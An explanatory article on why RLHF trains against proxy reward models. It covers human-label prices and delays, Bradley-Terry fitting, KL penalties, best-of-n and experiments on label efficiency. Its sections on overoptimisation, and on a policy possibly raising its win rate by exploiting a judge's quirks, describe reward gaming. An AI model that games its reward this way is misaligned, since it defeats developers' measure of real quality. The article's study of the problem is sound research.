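# Cost and delay of human feedback as the reason for proxy reward models in RLHF

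## How a reward model stands in for human judges

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, today usually a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where they can recognise a good output, such as a helpful answer, a faithful summary or a backflip by a simulated robot, but cannot write a rule that scores one. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as now one of several stages in training a language model, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

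People judge very little of what an RLHF run produces. They compare a limited sample of outputs, developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those comparisons, and training then uses the reward model's scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) explains that using human feedback directly as the reward was "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. With a reward model, the paper's agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements while people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI blog post, makes the more general point that when an objective is difficult or costly to measure, developers often have to optimise a cheaper proxy and be careful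 not to optimise it too much.

### One cycle on one prompt

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives a real example in which the question was who the president of South Africa is. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source because political posts change hands. A person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Two different models wrote the answers in the survey's dataset, but in an RLHF run both would usually come from the policy, which is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs.

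The person's choice is one comparison label. Developers ask for a choice rather than a mark out of ten because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The researchers showed each judge four candidate outputs at once, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more options.

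Next comes the reward model. It is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that returns a single number, so that a prompt and an answer go in and a score comes out. To connect scores with choices, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

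Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The formula turns the difference of 1.5 into a probability of 0.82 that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a score has no natural zero. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

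Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters so that its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The cross-entropy loss measures the mismatch as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Here that is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. Had the person picked Zuma, the loss would have been −log 0.18, or about 1.70. A label that contradicts a confident prediction also changes the reward model most, because the adjustment to the score difference is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected option (0.82 if the person had picked Zuma, instead of 0.18).

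These labels are noisy, so no reward model could predict every one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They kept in close contact with their labellers throughout, but the labellers still agreed with one another on only 72% of comparisons in the training data.

In the last step the policy produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards answers that score well. The usual objective is to maximise

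E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an output, π the policy in training and π_ref the policy it started from. The first term is the average score, which is the proxy reward that training maximises. The other term is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. KL divergence is the average, over outputs of the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For example, if training has made the Ramaphosa answer 20 times as probable, the logarithm is 3.0. With β at 0.05, the value in the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty takes 0.15 off the answer's score of 2.0.

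The penalty serves partly to keep the policy's outputs varied and, in some tasks, coherent. It also keeps them close to the kind of output that was labelled to train the reward model, which Ziegler and colleagues describe as staying in the range where the reward model is valid. The strength of the penalty depends on β. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, a score advantage of 1.5 multiplies an answer's odds by about 20. With β at 0.05, the factor is about ten trillion, even if the advantage comes from a mistake in the reward model. Real training runs may not reach this optimum. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their policy and the optimum after two million sampled outputs.

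The cycle can then start again with new comparisons of the trained policy's answers. Labels on outputs from the current policy, or a very recent version of it, are called on-policy labels. Repeating the rounds of labelling, refitting the reward model and training the policy is called iterated RLHF. Christiano and colleagues ran all the steps at once, collecting comparisons while the agent trained. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining.

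### Why every output needs a score

The training step usually uses a policy-gradient algorithm. The algorithm samples outputs from the current policy, obtains a score for each, and compares each score with a baseline such as the group's average. It then changes the parameters to make outputs above the baseline more probable and outputs below it less probable. If four answers to the South Africa question score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1.0, so the first answer becomes more probable, the last two become less probable, and the second stays roughly where it was. An output without a score contributes nothing, because the score determines whether its probability should rise or fall.

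An update changes the policy's typical outputs, so scores for its earlier outputs soon go out of date. Some reinforcement learning algorithms reuse stored experience at length, but Lambert explains that those common in RLHF work from recently generated samples. Both of the early language-model studies used proximal policy optimisation, which made four passes over each batch and then needed a new one.

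Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million sampled outputs per run, with between 5,000 and 60,000 human labels behind the reward model in their main experiments, so the model scored 33 to 400 outputs for every human label. Stiennon and colleagues used one million outputs per run, in batches of 512 for their smaller model and 256 for their larger one. Their roughly 65,000 human comparisons had already taken thousands of labeller hours. Having people judge all one million outputs in pairs would have taken about eight times as many hours for a single run. A second run with a different β would produce different outputs, which would need their own judgements.

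A factor of eight is mostly a matter of budget, and some developers could pay for it. The delay is harder to solve with money. Human judges would receive the work in about 2,000 to 4,000 batches, and the computers would stand idle after each one until the last judgement came back. A reward model removes the wait because it scores each batch as soon as the policy produces it, and it can do the same for every later run.

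### Best-of-n

A reward model is also useful without any further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters stay as they were, but the outputs that reach the user now follow a different distribution, and KL divergence can measure how different. The standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

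If all possible outputs are ranked by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1) at rank u, which concentrates near the top as n grows. The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the single-draw distribution is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. For the best of n draws, E[log u] is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.64 nats for 4 draws, 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000.

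For years researchers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, the system can always return the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps rising with n. The formula is nearly exact when the same output rarely turns up twice among the n draws. This is usually true of long free-form answers when n is modest, but not of yes-or-no answers.

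KL divergence is the usual measure of optimisation pressure, meaning how hard selection or training works to find outputs with a high proxy reward. In best-of-n, it grows only with the logarithm of n, so the method suits only light pressure. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before real quality began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to reach the same divergence. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the reward. They advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods, but it works well within a single method.

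### Price, judging time and turnaround

People who call human feedback "expensive" often mix up three quantities that can vary independently. The price of a label is what a developer pays for one usable comparison. Judging time is how long a person spends on that comparison. Label turnaround is the time from producing an output to having a usable judgement of it, including any queueing and quality checks.

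Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to choose between video clips of one to two seconds. Lambert describes commercial suppliers who deliver labels in weekly batches under contracts of around six weeks, so a comparison that took a labeller a few minutes may reach the training team days later. Hiring more people shortens the turnaround but saves no money. 512 labellers can judge a batch of 512 outputs in the time one labeller needs for a single output, but the developer still pays for 512 judgements. Cheaper labour lowers the price but does not shorten the wait.

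Fast turnaround can also lower label quality. Ziegler and colleagues sent outputs to labellers at Scale AI during training, kept at least 1,000 requests outstanding until nearly the end, and paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. This worked, but by the time checks exposed a careless labeller, some of that person's choices might already have gone into the reward model. The team concluded that collecting labels in batches was the better compromise, despite the longer wait.

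### Proxy error and overoptimisation

The proxy reward is supposed to track the gold reward, which is human judgement or, in simulations, a larger reward model that stands in for the human. "Gold" means only that it is the standard of comparison, and human judgement has faults too. For example, the labellers in Ziegler and colleagues' study strongly preferred summaries copied from the source text to ones people had written, a preference the researchers did not want to teach the model.

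Proxy error is the difference between the gain in proxy reward and the gain in gold reward, both measured from the starting policy. Overoptimisation is the stage at which further gains in proxy reward lower the gold reward. Writers often use one word for both, which causes confusion, as a hypothetical training run shows.

| KL divergence from start | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward | Proxy error |
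|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 nats | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 12 nats | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Between 2 and 6 nats, the proxy error more than triples but the outputs improve, so a developer who stopped at 2 nats out of caution would have missed this improvement. Between 6 and 12 nats, the policy overoptimises but remains better than it was before training. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without net harm, though it can also leave a policy worse than it started. Stiennon and colleagues observed the full progression with human judges. Light optimisation improved the summaries, further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Gao and colleagues also distinguish proxy error from overoptimisation, treating the gap between proxy and gold reward as a shortfall from the predicted reward and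 locating the peak of the gold reward separately.

During a real run, the developer sees only the first two columns of such a table. Filling in the others requires new human judgements of the current policy's outputs, with the same cost and delay that led developers to use a reward model.

The usual case for reward models is that the cost and delay of human feedback force developers to train against a proxy. That claim would weaken if a modest number of labels could train the policy directly, if people could judge quickly enough to stay in the loop, or if some other judge could replace them without becoming a proxy itself. The usual worry is that the proxy's error grows with optimisation pressure. For developers, the useful questions are how fast the error grows with a given number of labels, how much fresh labels slow that growth, and whether the gold reward peaks before or after training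 would have stopped anyway.

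## What human labels cost and how long they take

Developers rarely publish what they pay for comparison labels or how long they wait for them. Lambert calls the careful collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Most of the public evidence comes from his account of buying this data and from estimates that researchers made for their own studies.

### The price of one label

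As of 2026, Lambert puts one human preference at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a judgement from an AI model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) arrived at similar figures in *Human or Synthetic?*, which compares human and AI-generated training data at equal budgets. They based the human price on an earlier project that had paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples, or $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, and used the lower figure. Their AI-generated pairs cost 1.0 cents each for helpful conversations and 1.9 cents for summaries, including both writing and judging the text. A budget of $1,000 therefore bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 AI-generated conversation pairs. The $1.30 includes only the labellers' pay, so a developer who also has to write instructions and check the work would spend more.

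In 2023 the prices of human and AI labels were closer together. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that comparing two summaries of a Reddit post cost $0.67 with a human labeller and $0.06 with an AI. Google Cloud's labelling service then charged about $0.11 for every 50 words a labeller had to read, and a post with its two summaries averaged 304 words. For the AI price, they applied GPT-4's rates to 830 tokens (words or word fragments) of input and 61 of output, then doubled the result because the model judged every pair twice, with the order of the summaries swapped. Human labels cost more for longer texts because the service charged by the word. At Google's rate, comparing two 1,000-word answers would cost about $4.40.

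Labellers disagree, so one judgement is often not enough for a usable label. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent report in *HRLAIF* that a human comparison cost ¥6.3, with three people judging each pair. They collected nine answers to every prompt, which makes 36 possible pairs. GPT-3.5 labelled all the answers to a prompt for ¥0.32. The paper gives about ¥150 for the same work by people, although 36 pairs at ¥6.3 would cost ¥227. Human labels therefore cost between 470 and 710 times as much as GPT-3.5 labels.

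Discarded labels raise the price further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of $2 to $5 per comparison with three labellers, and recommends dropping pairs on which fewer than 70% of them agree. A two-to-one vote is 67% agreement, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs. If any two labellers agree 72% of the time, as in the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, all three agree on about 58% of pairs, and the price per pair kept is about $3.45 to $8.60. Measuring disagreement also adds to the cost. Ziegler and colleagues had five people answer each question in a 5% sample, which increased the number of judgements they paid for by a fifth.

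The price of a human label depends mostly on how long the judgement takes and who makes it. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 choices between short video clips took about five hours, or $36 of work at the US minimum wage. This is about 0.7 cents per label, roughly the price of an AI label today. Expert judgements of professional work cost far more. In *GDPval* (2025), a set of tasks from people's jobs on which OpenAI tests AI models, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess one piece of work. OpenAI valued this time at $86, using median wages. These experts were evaluating finished models, not labelling training data, but a developer training a model on such work would need someone to read it just as carefully.

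The table applies these prices to the 60,000 labels and two million outputs of the summarisation runs by Ziegler and colleagues.

| Price per judgement | Kind of judgement | 60,000 judgements | 2 million judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.007 | Choice between video clips at minimum wage, 2017 | $420 | $14,000 |
| $0.01 | AI judgement, 2026 (upper limit) | $600 | $20,000 |
| $1 | Human preference, 2026 (low end) | $60,000 | $2 million |
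| $10 | Human preference, 2026 (high end) | $600,000 | $20 million |
| $86 | Expert assessment of professional work, 2025 | $5.2 million | $172 million |

The price gap between human and AI labels will probably widen. Lambert points out that human labour costs about the same from year to year, while AI models get better at judging and cheaper for the same performance. He also reports that the leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so they evidently think a human label is worth far more than an AI one.

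### Buying labels from a vendor

According to Lambert, the companies that organise labellers cannot meet demand, so developers cannot always get labels when they need them. These companies favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, and a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Some companies have delivered the data they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

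After signing a contract, the developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions for the labellers. Developers have to book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks in advance. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a developer cannot easily postpone the work on realising that it would be better to label outputs from next month's model.

At the smaller end, a six-week contract with weekly deliveries typically costs about $500,000, which would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 labels at $1 to $10 each. The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks on calibration, working out how to correct the instructions. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, buyers throw out much of the first batches. They hope to see the labels improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. Larger contracts vary widely, and Meta went through 14 rounds of collection for Llama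 2.

These schedules cause particular trouble in RLHF because the most useful labels are on-policy, meaning they rate outputs from the current model. If a team's training software is not ready when a batch arrives, the labels become outdated as the model changes. If the model is not improving, the team has to keep paying for comparisons of outputs from a model it has lost confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that no final model used. Buying human-written example answers is less urgent because they do not depend on the current model's outputs.

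Delay also affects small studies that have no contract with a vendor. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that people take from seconds to minutes to answer a query, and that training has to cope with answers arriving unevenly. They cite a run by Christiano and colleagues in which a simulated robot's progress became irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. Many RLHF experiments use simulated judges, which answer immediately, so they provide no evidence about this problem.

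### Scoring every output by hand

The summarisation runs of Ziegler and colleagues, which used two million outputs and up to 60,000 labels, give an idea of what training without a reward model would involve. The policy learned from the outputs in batches of 512. Suppose each judgement, whether a label for the reward model or a direct score for one output, takes a person 30 seconds, and the developer pays a vendor $1 for it. Suppose also that labellers are available day and night, computation takes no time, and each update has to wait for all 512 scores.

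Scoring every output would then cost $2 million and take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years for one full-time person. The reward model's labels would cost $60,000 and take 500 hours. Each label in the study was a choice among four summaries, which would probably take longer than scoring one, so the comparison slightly favors the reward model. But even at $4 each, the labels would cost $240,000, less than an eighth of the cost of scoring every output.

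The total waiting time depends on the number of updates. Two million outputs in batches of 512 make about 3,900 updates, which have to happen in order because each batch comes from the policy that the previous update produced. If scores come back after an hour, the waiting adds up to 163 days. The run would take more than ten years with a one-day turnaround, and 75 years with weekly deliveries like those in Lambert's contracts.

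Hiring more people shortens the delay up to a point. The last column of the next table adds one hour to every batch for queueing and quality checks.

| Labellers working at once | Judging time per batch | Whole run, judging only | Whole run with the extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 hours | 694 days | 857 days |
| 16 | 16 minutes | 43 days | 206 days |
| 64 | 4 minutes | 11 days | 174 days |
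| 512 | 30 seconds | 1.4 days | 164 days |
| 5,120 | 30 seconds | 1.4 days | 164 days |

Hiring more than 512 labellers would not make this run finish sooner, because the extra people would have none of its outputs to judge. They could judge outputs for other runs, which would raise the developer's total throughput. The hour of queueing and checks remains however many people the developer hires.

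The table also weakens the argument from delay. If a developer kept 512 people available around the clock and skipped the checks, the total wait would be only 33 hours. For short, easy judgements, most of the delay comes from organising people and checking their work, and a developer could in principle pay to remove it. But the labels would be worse, as Ziegler and colleagues found when they collected labels during training. They partly blame the fast setup for their failure to notice that labellers were rewarding copied sentences.

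With expert judgements, the reading itself takes too long, and faster computers would not help. At 109 minutes per output, 3,900 updates would need about 296 days even if 512 experts started on every batch the moment it appeared. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes a similar calculation about using AI in office work. The *GDPval* tasks it considers take an expert 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review. If an expert has to review every AI draft, the work can go at most about 3.7 times as fast as before, even if the drafts appear instantly.

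Larger batches would reduce the number of waits. With 100 batches of 20,000 outputs and a turnaround of one day, the run would take 100 days. But the policy would change only 100 times, and people would judge 20,000 outputs before it could learn from any of them. Training could instead continue while labellers work on earlier batches. If an update takes a minute to compute and scores take a day, the policy will be 1,440 updates ahead of the outputs that people are judging. Scores that old would be of little use to the algorithms common in RLHF.

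A reward model avoids the choice because, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, labels no longer have to keep up with training. When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training, they fitted the reward model once at the start and 19 more times during the run. Three quarters of the labels due during training had to be in by the middle of the run. Even if policy training had paused for a day before each of the 19 refits, the delay would have been 19 days instead of more than ten years.

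### When price matters and when delay does

These calculations show why developers want a reward model, but the oldest evidence suggests that the price of labels need not keep that model inaccurate. Christiano and colleagues compared the $36 of labour used to train one of their Atari agents with about $25 for a day's rental of the computer that trained it. They concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. Their reward model had reduced the amount of human feedback by a factor of roughly 1,000, so judging everything at the same wage would have cost about $36,000 and taken 5,000 hours. With the reward model, ten times as many labels would have cost $360.

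That comparison held for video clips that anyone could judge in a few seconds. At today's $1 per label, the same 5,000 labels would cost $5,000, or 200 times the 2017 computing bill. For language models, the balance between labeling and computing costs depends on the developer's budget and on who judges the outputs.

Price matters most for small teams and expert work. In experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, $1,000 worth of human comparisons barely improved the models' helpfulness, and human data became competitive with AI-generated data only when they spent $13,000, a small sum for a company but not for many academic groups. Lambert observes that newcomers to RLHF often skip human data and use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model. At $86 per expert judgement, even the 60,000 labels for a reward model would cost $5.2 million. Few developers would buy that many, so most reward models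 for expert work would have to learn from much less data.

For a large developer with an ordinary task, delay is a greater problem than cost. The developer can afford several $500,000 contracts, and a second contract doubles the number of labels in each delivery, but the deliveries still come once a week. Between deliveries, the policy can go through thousands of updates and start producing outputs unlike any that people have judged, while the reward model continues to score them. A bigger budget fixes this only if it also buys faster turnaround. The developer can wait for new labels before training further, or keep training and accept that the reward model may be out of date.

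In some cases neither price nor delay is much of an obstacle. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. For two tasks in which a model continued a story in a particular style, Ziegler and colleagues needed only about 5,000 labels, which would cost $5,000 and take 42 hours at $1 and 30 seconds each. Labels collected before training worked as well as labels collected during it, so training would not have had to pause for labeling. Scoring all two million outputs by hand would still have been impractical, so these tasks needed a reward model too, but making it accurate did not require a large budget or a fast vendor.

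At less than a cent per judgement, an AI model could score all two million outputs for under $20,000, which is less than a third of the price of 60,000 human labels at $1 each, and there would be no wait for labellers. Lee and colleagues have trained policies directly on an AI model's scores, without fitting a reward model. The cost and delay of human feedback are still good reasons not to have people score every output, but they no longer make a separate reward model necessary. However, an AI judge is also a proxy, and finding out where it differs from human judgement requires human labels, with the same cost and delay per label.

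## Experiments on how many labels a reward model saves

The number of labels a developer has to buy depends on how much the reward model learns from each one. Researchers often measure this on a task whose true reward they know. They hide the reward, train a policy on comparisons alone, and count how many comparisons it takes to perform as well as a policy trained on the true reward.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

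Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of clips. Training the agent, selecting clips to compare and fitting the reward model ran asynchronously.

On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human choices per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also used a simulated judge that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of its choices, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This was probably because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually came just before a high reward, which made the task easier to learn.

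Human judges sometimes helped in the same way. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's score. The judges preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices beat the same kind of agent trained on the score. For a robot called Ant, the judges had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their labels worked much better than the simulated judge's.

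Each Atari run with human labels used 5,500 choices between two clips of 25 time steps, so people saw at most 275,000 of the run's 50 million steps, or about 0.55%. With 3,300 simulated labels, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Runs with human labels often did about as well as runs with 40% fewer simulated labels. The researchers attribute this to labelling mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and bursts of labels that all covered the same stretch of training.

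Qbert was the clearest failure. With labels from the simulated judge, the agent eventually came close to normal performance, but with human labels it never got past the first level. Short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch, so more labels of the same kind might not have helped. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences between games may be due to chance.

Besides the backflip, the method taught other behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg after 800 choices, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the results by eye.

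### A language task with a known reward

Ziegler and colleagues ran a similar test with text. They trained a classifier to distinguish positive from negative Amazon reviews and treated its score as the true reward for continuing a story cheerfully. A simulated judge always chose the continuation with the highest score. A policy trained using 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices did nearly as well as one that received the classifier's score for every output.

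The researchers then asked people which continuations were more positive and happy. In 77% of cases, people preferred the continuations from a policy trained on 5,000 human choices to those from one trained on the classifier's score. The reward model had learned to match the classifier's scores well, but a test with a simulated judge cannot reveal that those scores are a poor substitute for what people want.

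Few teams can afford to repeat tests with people. For the story task, quadrupling the labels from 5,000 to 20,000 made almost no difference, and the policy trained on the larger set won 52% of comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, a policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 15,000 in 79% of comparisons but beat one trained on 30,000 in only 40%. The extra 30,000 labels are unlikely to have made the policy worse. Separate training runs vary a lot, and the team could not pay for enough of them to average out the noise.

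### Efficient Exploration at Scale

A simulated judge makes large, controlled comparisons affordable. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind used one in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) to compare four ways of using the same labels. Their policy was a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open-weight language model, that had been trained on example answers but had not yet gone through RLHF. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other common uses.

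The judge was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real human choices. It scored two answers, turned the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and picked the winner at random with that probability. An answer with an 82% chance of winning lost 18% of the time, which imitates noisy human labels. After training, the same judge compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's answers on 1,000 new prompts. The win rate is the average probability that the judge preferred the trained policy's answer, and it starts at 50%.

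| Method | Answers the judge compares | When training happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting policy | Once, after all labels are in |
| Periodic | Two from the latest policy | From scratch after every 25,600 labels, using all labels so far |
| Online | Two random answers out of 16 from the current policy | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The most informative pair out of 16 from the current policy | After every 64 labels |

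In the online method, the reward model scores 32 answers for every label the judge gives. After each batch of 64 labels, it scores 16 answers to each of the 64 labelled prompts and to each of another 64 prompts that the judge has not seen, for a total of 2,048. The policy then trains on the pairs the judge saw and on pairs that the reward model ranks far apart, such as the best and worst of the 16. Even for the pairs the judge saw, the training signal is the reward model's predicted probability, not the judge's choice.

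The team also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. The best version did better than offline training but was not competitive with the online method. The simulated judge answered immediately and cost little, so neither delay nor price explains this result. The reward model helped in these experiments because it produced more improvement from each label.

The training signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats the other answer, minus 0.5. If the reward model gives one answer a 90% chance of winning, that answer gets +0.4 and the other gets −0.4. Online methods that use this signal improve for a while and then collapse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version avoids the collapse but gives a worse final policy. Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive number, called an affirmative nudge, to every signal.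 With a nudge of 0.05, the signals would become +0.45 and −0.35. These no longer cancel, so on balance training makes the policy's own answers slightly more probable. Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the collapse but do not explain why.

**Measuring uncertainty.** The information-directed method adds an ensemble to the reward model, which is a group of 100 small networks that each predict the judge's choice. It works as follows:

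1. The main body of the reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, which every member of the ensemble receives.
2. Each member has two parts whose outputs it adds together. One part has random parameters that never change, and the other learns from the labels.
3. Where there are many relevant labels, the learning parts come to offset the random ones, and the members agree. Where there are few, the random parts still matter and the members disagree.
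4. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. Each member predicts the winner of every pair, and the judge receives the pair on which the predictions vary most.

The ensemble increases the number of parameters by less than 5%. Unlike a single reward model, it can distinguish an evenly balanced preference from a lack of knowledge. If all 100 members give an answer a 50% chance of being preferred, their variance is zero, and one more label would be mostly noise. If half the members give it 10% and half give it 90%, the variance is 0.16, and a label will help to show which half is wrong. For a prompt in the paper that asks whether a passage about drinking water is positive or negative, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

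### A measured tenfold saving and a projected thousandfold one

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed training matched what offline training achieved with 200,000. This measured saving of more than tenfold combines the effects of three improvements that offline training lacked: answers from the current policy, the affirmative nudge and the selection of informative pairs. Online training with random pairs already did much better than offline training, so a developer who regularly collects on-policy labels should expect to save less than tenfold by adding the ensemble.

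The paper's other headline figure is a saving of 1,000 times, with one million labels doing the work of one billion. It comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rates,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^−b

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants that differ between methods. If both curves hold, the number of offline labels needed to match n information-directed labels grows as a power of n. Going from 20,000 labels that match 200,000 to one million that match one billion implies a power of about 2.2. If the power were really 1.8, the saving at one million labels would be about 230 times instead of 1,000.

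The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment. The formula assumes that every method eventually approaches a 100% win rate. If offline training levels off earlier, no number of offline labels would match the better method, and the ratio would be meaningless. The thousandfold saving is therefore a guess about an untested range, though the tenfold saving is good evidence that the method works with this judge.

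It is also uncertain how much of the tenfold saving would remain with real people. The judge that supplied the labels also measured the win rate, so a policy could have raised its win rate by exploiting the judge's quirks instead of giving better answers. The judge's random errors followed the same Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes. Human errors fit that formula less well, because people get tired, misread answers and disagree about what matters. The judge also replied instantly, whereas collecting 20,000 human labels in batches of 64 would mean waiting for people more than 300 times.

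Noisier labels would not necessarily shrink the saving, since they would also hurt offline training. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and fully as efficient as simulated ones, except on Ant, where they were better. The greater danger is that people may find informative pairs harder to judge than random pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing questions only for how informative they are can produce questions that people struggle to answer. If labellers guessed more often on the pairs the ensemble selected, the information-directed method would lose more than the others.

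### Choosing which pairs to label

Active selection, which means choosing which pairs to label instead of labelling random ones, has had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models and asked people to label the 10% of candidate pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

In the most direct test on human judgements of text, none of three methods for selecting which comparisons to label clearly beat random choice. Gleave and Irving (2022) report this test in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, using human comparisons of Reddit summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Their algorithms could reveal 4,096 labels, picking each from 16 random candidates. Disagreement within the ensemble was a poor guide to its mistakes, explaining at most 13% of the variation in error.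 Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model. The Google DeepMind ensemble uses fixed random networks to make its members differ. Gleave and Irving could select only from existing pairs, so their results may understate how much selection can help.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper from the Google DeepMind line of work, was much more positive, finding that an ensemble-like reward model and double Thompson sampling greatly reduced the number of queries. Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible versions of the reward from the model's uncertainty and selects the best answer under each for comparison, so both answers tend to be good. The labels improved only the reward model, while the language model stayed fixed.

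Results differ when the labels train the policy directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy to favour the preferred answer in each pair, with no separate reward model. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected answers from 30 language models and had an AI judge label one pair per prompt. They used each set of labels once to train a policy with DPO and once to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

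| Selection method | Pair it tends to choose | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two good answers | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | A good answer and a bad one | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

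InfoMax is close to the selection rule in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, but it did worse than random selection for DPO and only slightly better for the reward model. Pairs with a large gap in quality worked best for both. With such pairs, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced better policies than 60,000 labels on random pairs. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 labels to match the full set without active selection.

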